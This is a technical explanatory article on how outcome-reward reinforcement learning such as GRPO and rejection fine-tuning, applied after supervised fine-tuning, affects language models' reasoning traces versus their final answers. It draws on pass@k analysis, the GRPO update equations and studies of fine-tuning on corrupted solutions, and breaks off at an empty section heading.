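# Does outcome-reward reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning change how a model reasons, or only which answers it gives?

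## What is trained, and what could change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Many developers now train these models to write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question.

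A model's reasoning is commonly trained in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to reproduce example texts, in this case questions with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has the model write its own solutions and makes those that end in a correct answer more likely. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) call this sequence "SFT-then-RL" in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. Developers use the same methods on vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

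Hardly anyone disputes that the reinforcement learning stage can raise scores in mathematics and programming, but it is much less clear how it changes the model to do so. The reward depends on the final answer, and a model can start giving more right answers in several quite different ways.

### One problem, two stages

Suppose a bakery bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? A worked solution is "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18. Answer: 18."

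In SFT, the developer supplies that whole text. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each token in it, in the steps as well as the final answer, given the question and the solution so far. For example, after "4 × 12 =" the target is "48", even if the model would have written something else.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer supplies the question and the correct answer, 18, but no worked solution. The model samples several complete responses, called rollouts, and a program compares each final answer with 18.

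| Working in the rollout | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 + 12 = 16, 30 − 16 = 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 30 = 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 28 | 28 | 0 |

Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less so. The rollout that contains "46" has two arithmetic errors that cancel, so it receives the same reward as the flawless one. The rollout that ends in 28 has correct multiplication but receives no reward.

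*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) strictly defines an outcome reward as one that depends on the sequence only through its final token. In practice, developers often add a small reward for correct formatting. When a program checks the answer, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding answers with supervising steps before the current reasoning models existed. Their paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used grade-school word problems. They counted SFT on full solutions as process-based because it supervises each step. Their simplest outcome-based method, now known as rejection fine-tuning, was to sample solutions, keep those with the right answer and fine-tune the model on them.

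The current form of the pipeline comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 776,000 training examples, each a mathematics problem with a worked solution, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 of the questions. For this second stage they introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against others for the same question. The reward came from a separate neural network that they had trained to score responses, not directly from an answer-checking program.

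*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced that network with fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic. The rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, with no constraint on what the reasoning contained. The paper describes two models that people often confuse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without SFT, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with SFT on thousands of example traces, then reinforcement learning, then further rounds of both. Its reward also included the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. Because that part of the reward depends on the trace, R1 is not a pure case of outcome reward.

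Claims in the later literature about what reinforcement learning changed are relative to the starting model, meaning the model as it stood just before reinforcement learning. In some experiments that is a base model, in others a model that follows instructions, and in others a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, so a change found in one experiment may not appear in another with a different starting model.

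### The question stated exactly

A model that writes its trace first and its answer second has a response probability that splits into two parts:

P(trace, answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

This factorization is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about how the model works. We call its two parts the trace factor and the answer factor. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, write the same factorization for a vision-language model that takes an image, writes a chain of reasoning and then gives a quality score. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) defines its training objective in the same order, first sampling a trace and then predicting the answer from the question and the trace.

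The question also appears in the answer factor because it stays in the model's input while the model writes its answer. Information can therefore travel from question to answer through the trace, directly, or both ways. Li and colleagues call the first route the mediated path and the second the direct path.

The probability of a correct answer is the sum, over all possible traces, of the product of the two factors. In a simple example, traces are either good or bad, and the starting model writes each kind half the time. It answers correctly after 90% of good traces and 10% of bad ones, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. If training changes only the trace factor, so that 75% of traces are good, accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If training instead changes only the answer factor, so that the model answers correctly after half of its bad traces, accuracy also rises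 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Average accuracy and average reward are the same in the two cases, but in one the model writes better reasoning, and in the other it has become better at answering despite what it wrote. The question is how far, and in what way, outcome-reward training moves each factor from the starting model. The same weights compute both factors, so an update that mainly improves one may well disturb the other.

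### Four possible changes

The two factors are still too coarse, because experimenters measure at least four different things: which traces the model samples, whether the steps in them are correct, whether the answer depends on them, and what the network computes internally. The bakery problem is enough to show how these differ.

Suppose the starting model finds the number of rolls half the time by multiplication and half the time by repeated addition, 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48, and after training it multiplies nine times in ten. The mix of traces has changed, but every step is still correct and the answer still follows from the working. The weights determine these probabilities, so something inside the network must have changed. A small change in how it computes the first token's probabilities would be enough, and the internal machinery for multiplying and subtracting could stay the same.

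The steps can become more correct while the plan stays the same. For example, a model that used to write "4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 30 = 18" might now write "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18". The method and the answer are unchanged, and in both versions the model may copy its answer from the last number in the trace. Correctness is a property of traces, so it can improve only if the model starts to write some traces more often. But the model can also change how often it writes certain traces without becoming more correct, as the switch from addition to multiplication shows.

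A correct step also needs a definition. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators judge the steps, and defined trace error as the share of problems with a correct final answer in which at least one step was wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. The program accepts a trace only if each step uses quantities the trace has already defined, takes exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, and gets the arithmetic right, and the trace ends at the quantity the question asks for. For example, if the bakery also had 12 customers, the program would reject a trace that multiplied 4 trays by 12 customers, even though every line would have the right number.

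Changes in whether the answer depends on the trace are harder to see, because they can occur without any visible difference in the text. For example, a model might write the same correct trace, ending in 18, and answer 18 both before and after training. If an experimenter edits the trace to read "4 × 12 = 58, 58 − 30 = 28" before the model answers, the starting model might follow the edit and answer 28, while the trained model still answers 18. Unedited responses would not reveal this difference. They show only that the trace and the answer agree, which is called trace-answer consistency. This is a weaker property than causal dependence, which takes an intervention to establish.

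*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an outsider can check a trace is separate from whether the answer depends on it. A trace may be easy to verify and have no influence on the answer, or the answer may depend on a trace that is too vague for an outsider to follow, such as "the tray thing first, then take off the sold ones".

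Training can change a model's internal computation without changing the text it writes or how it responds to the experimenter's edits. For example, the starting model might produce "48" by retrieving a memorised product, while the trained model adds 12 four times over successive layers of the network. Only measurements of the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, could distinguish the two. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) treats internal change as a separate question and tracks the internal features of small instruction-tuned models while GRPO trains them on Tic-Tac-Toe. Because the text and the internal computation can change separately, there is also a limit to what can be inferred from an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues warn that such a trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

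### Pass@k

Much of the dispute has centered on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses has the correct answer. This measure ignores the reasoning trace. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its score on a benchmark is the average over the benchmark's questions.

Nobody knows p, so experimenters have to estimate. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who took the measure over from earlier work on program generation. They draw n responses to a question, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

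1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all possible selections of k responses from the n, and the numerator counts the selections that contain only wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of selections that would have failed.

With n = 5 responses, c = 2 of them correct and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, of which C(3, 2) = 3 contain no correct response, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Putting the observed success rate, 2/5, into the formula for known p instead gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. For k above 1 it is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so errors in the estimate of p do not cancel.

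In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended pass@k from code to mathematics and visual reasoning. Pass@k measures how reliable a model is when k is small and how many questions it can solve at all when k is large. These can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.45, while average pass@100 falls from above 0.99 to 0.50.

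The measure is less reliable in mathematics than in programming, because a model can easily guess a short numerical answer but can seldom pass a set of program tests by luck. In the synthetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, so uniform guessing would score a pass@100 of about 0.99. Yue and colleagues recognise the problem, and for some of the hardest questions they check the traces by hand to see whether any correct answers came with correct working.

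### Three positions

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or improves selection as fundamental and unresolved. A third main position is that the reasoning trace may be irrelevant.

- **Sharpening.** Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on reasoning paths the starting model already produces, as Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, put it, and adds no new ones; Yue and colleagues make the main case for this view, and Shao and colleagues had suggested something close to it in 2024.
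- **New procedures.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training makes single steps reliable enough for a model to complete long sequences of them that it practically never completed before, and that this amounts to a new capability.
- **Bypass.** Answers improve along the direct path from question to answer, and the trace is a by-product of the required format; Li and colleagues state this as one of three hypotheses, next to a gain that runs through the trace and a gain that uses both paths.

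Whether a model "already produces" a solution depends on how many samples it is allowed, so sharpening and new procedures are less distinct than the labels suggest. Yue and colleagues grant that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many samples, so they rest their case on budgets such as 128 or 1,024. Wang and colleagues treat a capability as missing when 128 samples contain no success. In their example, a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, a full solution has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The chance of at least one success is then about 27% in 128 samples and about 92% in 1,024, so the same model would probably count as lacking the ability on the smaller budget and having it on the larger.

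The bypass position concerns a different question and is compatible with either of the other two. Pass@k depends only on answers, so no pass@k curve can support the bypass position or rule it out.

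## How a reward for the answer alone reaches the reasoning

The program that checks the answer returns a numerical reward without reading the reasoning trace. That reward can change the trace only because the model samples the trace and answer together, as one sequence of tokens called a rollout. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training that makes a successful rollout more probable raises the probability of its reasoning tokens along with the answer, whether the reasoning is good or bad.

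### One GRPO update

To start an update, the model writes a group of G rollouts for each question, and the checker gives each rollout a reward, here 1 or 0. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 in all.

GRPO then converts rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

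A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the bakery example, two of the four rollouts ended in the right answer, 18. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes have an advantage of +1 and the two failures −1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the wrong "46" in the rollout whose errors cancel gets +1, and the correct "4 × 12 = 48" in the rollout that went wrong later gets −1. In *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in vision-language models because one number for the whole response cannot separate the contributions of its steps.

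With 0/1 rewards and n successes in a group of G rollouts, the formula gives each success an advantage of √((G−n)/n) and each failure an advantage of −√(n/(G−n)). If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the 15 failures has an advantage of −0.26.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Two mechanisms limit how much the weights change.

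The first is clipping. Developers often make several small updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. With a common clip setting of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout gets no further push once the ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a failed rollout gets none once the ratio drops below 0.8. A token sampled with probability 0.50 can therefore rise to about 0.60 before the push stops. The setting varies a lot. DeepSeek used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so the upward push stopped only once the ratio passed 11, and warned that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens.

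The second device is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting model. For each token the penalty is

P_ref/P − log(P_ref/P) − 1

where P is the current probability and P_ref the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise; for a token whose probability has doubled, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. A coefficient then scales it, and for R1-Zero this was 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty tied the model to its own recent past more than to the starting model. Some later experiments set the coefficient to zero. In such runs no term in the objective keeps the traces close to the style of the starting model.

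The original GRPO formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a long failed rollout gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. With an advantage of −1, a failed rollout of 100 tokens puts −0.01 on each token, while one of 1,000 tokens puts −0.001 on each. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may account for part of the growth in response length that DeepSeek observed in R1-Zero. Longer traces after training are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

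### Groups that produce no update

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds only the drift penalty to the update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact size of the update for 0/1 rewards, ignoring clipping and the penalty. One direction in weight space makes the average success more probable, and another makes the average failure more probable. The update is the difference between the first direction and the second, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G, where n is the number of successes in a group of G answers. With G = 8, it is 0.50 for four successes, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or eight.

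If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With G = 8, this is below 1% at p = 0.5 but about 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

Two popular variants of GRPO differ from it mainly in which questions they use and how much each one counts. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples other questions to replace them. Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced, doesn't divide by the standard deviation (or by length), so very hard and very easy questions count for less than in GRPO. Neither variant provides a training signal on questions the model never gets right. Outcome reward works only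 on traces for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the starting model largely determines which questions those are.

### Which features of a trace become more common

The same step may occur in both successful and failed rollouts, so a single rollout's advantage is of little use for predicting what the model will learn from a group. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) worked out the group's net effect on any feature of a trace, for use in an experiment where a program could check every step of a symbol-rewriting task. The feature can be anything that is either present or absent, such as a multiplication, a particular mistake or the word "wait".

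Let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that contain it. Adding up the advantages of all rollouts with the feature gives

k⁺ × √((G−n)/n) − k⁻ × √(n/(G−n)) = √(n(G−n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n)]

The bracket is the share of successes with the feature minus the share of failures with it. The factor in front is always positive in a mixed group, so the bracket determines the sign. The result is best read as the direction in which training pushes the feature, because the derivation ignores clipping, the drift penalty and differences in length, and it counts advantages, not actual changes in probability. A change in one feature can also change others that share its tokens or weights.

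With G = 8 and n = 4, the advantages are +1 and −1, and some possible cases are:

| Feature | Successes with it (of 4) | Failures with it (of 4) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer hard to guess | 3 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Valid reasoning, answer easy to guess | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Arithmetic slip that usually spoils the answer | 1 | 3 | −1/2 |
| Invalid shortcut that usually gives the right answer | 3 | 1 | +1/2 |

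In the first case, valid reasoning helps the model get the answer right, so training makes it more common even though the checker does not evaluate it. In the second, the model can guess the answer without valid reasoning, so the reasoning is equally frequent in successful and failed rollouts, and training puts no pressure on it. The slip becomes less common even though one successful rollout contains it and every token in that rollout received +1. The invalid shortcut gets the same positive pressure as the valid reasoning in the first case because the formula has no term for validity.

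We can therefore expect outcome reward to improve reasoning only if valid traces lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do, which is an empirical question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) assumes this condition in its theorem that GRPO on average favors correct reasoning. The assumption is plausible for long calculations with unusual answers but much less plausible for multiple-choice questions.

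Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, consider multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that guesses at random gets four of 16 rollouts right on average. If the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, its success rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325, and fewer than a third of its successes come from reasoning. GRPO gives the guessed and the reasoned successes the same advantage, and clipping does not reduce it, because clipping limits only the probability ratio. They also sorted the answers in a standard set of about 7,400 competition-style mathematics problems and found that 56% have a form with a limited number of possible values, such as a small whole number. But a uniform guess is right less than 5% of the time for the largest such class, whole numbers from −10 to 10, and 0.5% of the time for the next largest.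 A model that has learned which answers are typical would presumably do better than uniform guessing, but still far worse than one in four.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on these problems. GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH-500, which has free-answer problems, from 48.4% to 56.6%, but lowered it on the multiple-choice set AQuA from 31.9% to 29.5%. Their own variant, which gives every success the same weight however rare successes are in its group, reached 53.6% on MATH-500 and 35.4% on AQuA. The variant reduces the weight of rare lucky guesses, but a lucky guess still counts as much as a solution in the same group.

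### Right answers from wrong working

Mistakes that cancel, as in the bakery rollout with "46", are one way to reach a right answer through wrong steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists others. In one, the model builds a list of numbers that violates the problem's conditions, but their squares happen to have the same sum as those of the correct list. In another, which gives the paper its title, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and then states the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

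Rollouts that reach the correct answer through invalid steps are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check correct rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and it found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of them. The exact share depends on the judge. Several of the models they tried as judges flagged harmless things like unsimplified fractions.

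They then ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, while the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. This would be expected if training scaled up all correct rollouts by the same factor. Suppose that 28% of rollouts are correct and sound and another 12% are correct but flawed. If both double, accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, and the flawed share of correct rollouts stays at 30%. Sound reasoning can still become more common among all rollouts, because it leads to wrong answers less often than flawed reasoning does. But GRPO doesn't directly reward a correct rollout more for having sound reasoning.

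Ding and colleagues also tried treating the flawed successes as failures. The model improved more slowly at first but scored clearly higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, later in training. Their explanation is that flawed successes help the model while it can hardly produce a sound solution, and hinder it once it can. The experiment fits that explanation, but adding a judge also provides information that a pure outcome reward does not.

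### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning uses the same checker only to filter rollouts. It runs SFT on those that pass and discards the rest. Every token of an accepted rollout is a training target, including those in any wrong steps. In the formula above, the method uses k⁺/n but does not subtract k⁻/(G−n).

With small updates on fresh samples, rejection fine-tuning can make a mistake rarer, as GRPO does, even when some accepted rollouts contain it. For example, the arithmetic slip that occurs in one success and three failures appears in half of the model's current rollouts but only a quarter of the accepted ones, so training on the accepted ones makes it rarer. In general, the accepted share minus the overall share equals (G−n)/G times the bracket in the formula, so it has the same sign as the bracket. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples from the current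 model and a very small step, rejection fine-tuning moves the weights in the same direction as ordinary outcome-reward reinforcement learning. The methods differ when the developer trains repeatedly on a limited set of accepted rollouts. The model then learns to reproduce those texts, mistakes included, and has no failed rollouts from which to learn which steps also lead to wrong answers.

How often the developer draws new samples should therefore matter a great deal, and the published comparisons are consistent with this. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, took questions from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled from the current model at every iteration, four rollouts per question. Their best version of rejection fine-tuning borrows the probability ratio and clipping from GRPO. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks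 was:

| Starting model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning, basic | Rejection fine-tuning with clipping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

Rejection fine-tuning was faster early on, but the model's outputs soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that GRPO's lead over a plainer reinforcement learning algorithm came mostly from ignoring groups in which every answer is wrong. The plainer algorithm makes every response in such a group less likely, which hurt performance. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise reports little difference between GRPO and a variant that reinforces only above-average rollouts. That test used a one-billion-parameter model, grade-school word problems and 80 training steps, probably too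 few for differences to build up.

### The controlled comparison

The most careful comparison so far gave GRPO a clear lead. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (October 2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model that had not been fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and tested an explanation other researchers had proposed for GRPO's success. They had suggested that GRPO effectively selects questions of medium difficulty, because unanimous groups have no effect, and that a supervised method might do as well with the same questions.

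The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers. For example, one problem takes the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. Chaudhry used three sets of training questions:

- an easy set of 100, each of which the starting model had solved at least six times in eight;
- a mixed set of 100, about a third each easy, medium and hard;
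- a curated set, consisting of the 73 mixed questions that the starting model had solved between one and seven times in eight.

GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight fresh rollouts for each of eight questions per step, or 19,200 rollouts. For rejection fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled from the starting model once, drawing 192 rollouts per question, which also makes 19,200 for a set of 100 questions. Each condition had three runs. Rejection fine-tuning had the benefit of a search over nine settings for each question set, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses and success criterion before training.

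Accuracy on 300 new problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, was 67.3% before training and as follows afterwards:

| Method | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, three rounds | not tested | not tested | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO led by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 percentage points. Curation did not help rejection fine-tuning, contrary to Chaudhry's prediction. It did not help GRPO either. This makes sense because GRPO was already skipping unanimous groups, whose share on the mixed set rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end. So the choice of questions does not explain GRPO's lead in this experiment.

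Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems. Models trained with one round of rejection fine-tuning solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models solved between 41% and 58%. One weakness of this comparison is that Chaudhry kept every correct rollout for rejection fine-tuning. Easy questions yield far more correct rollouts, so only 595 of the 7,961 accepted from the mixed set came from hard questions. A cap on rollouts per question might have narrowed the gap.

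Fresh samples account for some of the 10.9-point gap. In the three-round version, each round sampled from the model produced by the previous round, which recovered 3.2 points. The remaining 7.7 could come from learning from failures, but also from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, from a higher learning rate, or from GRPO's additional rollouts on the curated set. Xiong and colleagues refreshed the samples at every iteration and found almost no gap. Together, the two studies suggest that sampling from the current model matters at least as much as learning from failures, though nobody has run Chaudhry's task with rejection fine-tuning refreshed at every step.

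Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with each of two rewards unrelated to correctness. A random reward cut accuracy to 47.7%. A format reward, given for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, left it at 63.7%. However, when the models sampled answers at random from their full distribution, the starting model was right 42.5% of the time, the model trained with the format reward 60.3%, and the GRPO model trained on the same mixed questions 77.1%. About half of the improvement in sampled accuracy could therefore come from stating an answer properly and stopping, without any better reasoning. Given 64 tries, the starting model solved 98% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models about 96%, so on this task training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't increase the number it could solve.

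Length complicates the results somewhat, because GRPO models wrote longer traces and more often hit the 4,352-token limit, which counts as a wrong answer. GRPO would still have led by 6 to 8 points on the test problems even if every cut-off response from rejection fine-tuning had been right and every one from GRPO wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's responses, too many to draw a conclusion.

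### What the objective permits

None of Chaudhry's measurements concerned the validity of the steps, and neither does the quantity that training maximizes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, split the gradient of the outcome-reward objective along the same line as the trace factor and the answer factor:

gradient = average of reward × [∇ log P(trace | question) + ∇ log P(answer | question, trace)]

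Here ∇ is the direction of weight change that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and the average is over sampled rollouts. The first term makes the sampled trace more probable, and the second makes the sampled answer more probable after that trace. The same reward multiplies both terms, so outcome reward can raise accuracy by improving the trace, the step from trace to answer, or both.

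The second term can even teach the model to disregard its own reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6. They use it to criticize two other training methods, which push the model towards "6" at full strength after any trace, even a bad one. Under outcome reward, this happens only if the model itself writes "6" after the flawed trace, and training then makes both the trace and the contradictory answer more probable.

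The strength of this effect depends on how far the trace already settles the answer. If the answer is a single token and the model gets it right with probability p after a given trace, the expected push on the network's score for that token is p(1 − p), before GRPO's rescaling. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. A model that nearly always copies the last number of its trace has p near 1 if that number is right and near 0 if it is wrong, so most of its improvement has to come from writing better traces. If the trace for a four-option question is vague, p is somewhere in the middle, and the model can gain as much from getting better at picking the option directly as from writing better traces.

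## What the starting model brings to reinforcement learning

Outcome-reward training needs a starting model that sometimes reaches a right answer and states it in a form the checker can read. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) connects this requirement to the classical problem of exploration: training works if the base model already gives the desired behavior enough probability.

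Developers usually choose SFT traces that are correct as well as readable, because they assume a model should learn good reasoning before reinforcement learning refines it. How far that assumption holds seems to depend on the task and the quality of the reward.

### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Misra and colleagues put it to a severe test. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To find out which mistakes such a model really makes, they first ran GRPO on a lightly fine-tuned copy, collected 601 test responses with wrong answers and sorted them by hand. Six types of error covered 93.5% of the responses:

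- an arithmetic mistake;
- a number that comes from nowhere;
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing;
- a valid number in the wrong place;
- an unnecessary extra step;
- a missing step.

A program then planted one type of error in the first or last equation of correct traces and recalculated everything after it. In the bakery problem, a wrong operation in the last step would give "4 × 12 = 48. 48 + 30 = 78. Answer: 78." Some training sets kept the wrong answer that followed from the error, some put the right answer after the wrong working, and some put a wrong answer after correct working. The share of corrupted examples ran from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. Six error types, two locations, three combinations of trace and answer, and ten shares make 360 training sets, or 361 with the uncorrupted one. After SFT on one of these sets, each model had the same GRPO run on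 the original problems.

The main measure was pass@2 on 1,319 test problems. With SFT alone, it fell from 43.61% for the uncorrupted training set to an average of 13.80% for the fully corrupted ones. After GRPO, the average at every level of corruption was within half a percentage point of the 60.71% reached with the uncorrupted set. The model trained on the worst set got almost no answers right after SFT, but after GRPO no model scored more than 1.83 points below the one trained on the uncorrupted set.

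Part of this recovery may have been easy. Training on correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most damage on average, but a model trained that way could still reason well before giving a useless final answer, so GRPO would have had to repair only the answer factor. However, accuracy also recovered in models trained on wrong working.

Misra and colleagues then reduced SFT to a minimum by replacing the word problems with single additions, each with a one-sentence trace. In one version, they made the sums wrong (for example, 655 + 115 = 26). They call these traces "form-only".

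| SFT before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K traces | 60.71% |
| 8 form-only traces, correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 form-only traces, wrong sums | 69.30% |

Across sets of 8 to 256 examples, the best result with correct sums was 69.82%, slightly above the best with wrong sums, so the results don't show that wrong sums are better. Surprisingly, nearly all of these tiny sets beat all 361 of the full-length ones. Misra and colleagues suggest that heavy training on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries during GRPO. They didn't test this, and the two kinds of set differ in both size and content.

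### Form and function

Misra and colleagues infer from these results that a model learns form (the layout of a response) from SFT and discovers function (the reasoning itself) through reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the first half is good. Without SFT, GRPO produced badly formatted traces, and the evaluation counted only answers that followed a fixed marker, so some of the failures behind the 35.00% score may have been correct answers in the wrong format. The base model scored 21.99% on a single try before any training, which puts its pass@2 somewhere between 22% and 39%, so GRPO without SFT may have achieved little. With 32 tries, the same GRPO-only model reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the other models, so it could evidently solve most of the problems, but unreliably. Chaudhry's format reward, which recovered about half of GRPO's gain in sampled accuracy, also fits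 this account.

The second half is much less secure. Misra and colleagues read traces only in the preliminary run that gave them their list of errors. For the main GRPO runs they report only accuracy, so they cannot say whether the planted errors disappeared from the traces. I would guess that most did, because GSM8K answers are hard to get right by luck and a model this small can hardly do several steps of arithmetic without writing them out.

 

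Still, recovered accuracy does not prove recovered reasoning, and the evidence above does not include a check on whether the traces were valid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) measured both the accuracy of answers and the validity of traces. It trained some models on correct traces and others on traces swapped between problems, so that each trace was unrelated to its question. The models trained on swapped traces kept outperforming those trained on correct ones, while consistently writing invalid traces. For some models trained on correct traces, GRPO raised accuracy but made the traces less valid.

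Misra and colleagues also report that accuracy after SFT is practically uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of tries). This adds little to the recovery result, because the models fine-tuned on GSM8K traces have such similar accuracy after GRPO that most of the remaining variation is probably noise.

Correct traces may also have benefits that this test could not reveal, because its training and test problems were equally hard. Puduppully and colleagues found that, on problems deeper than those in training, models trained on clean traces did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones.

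### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

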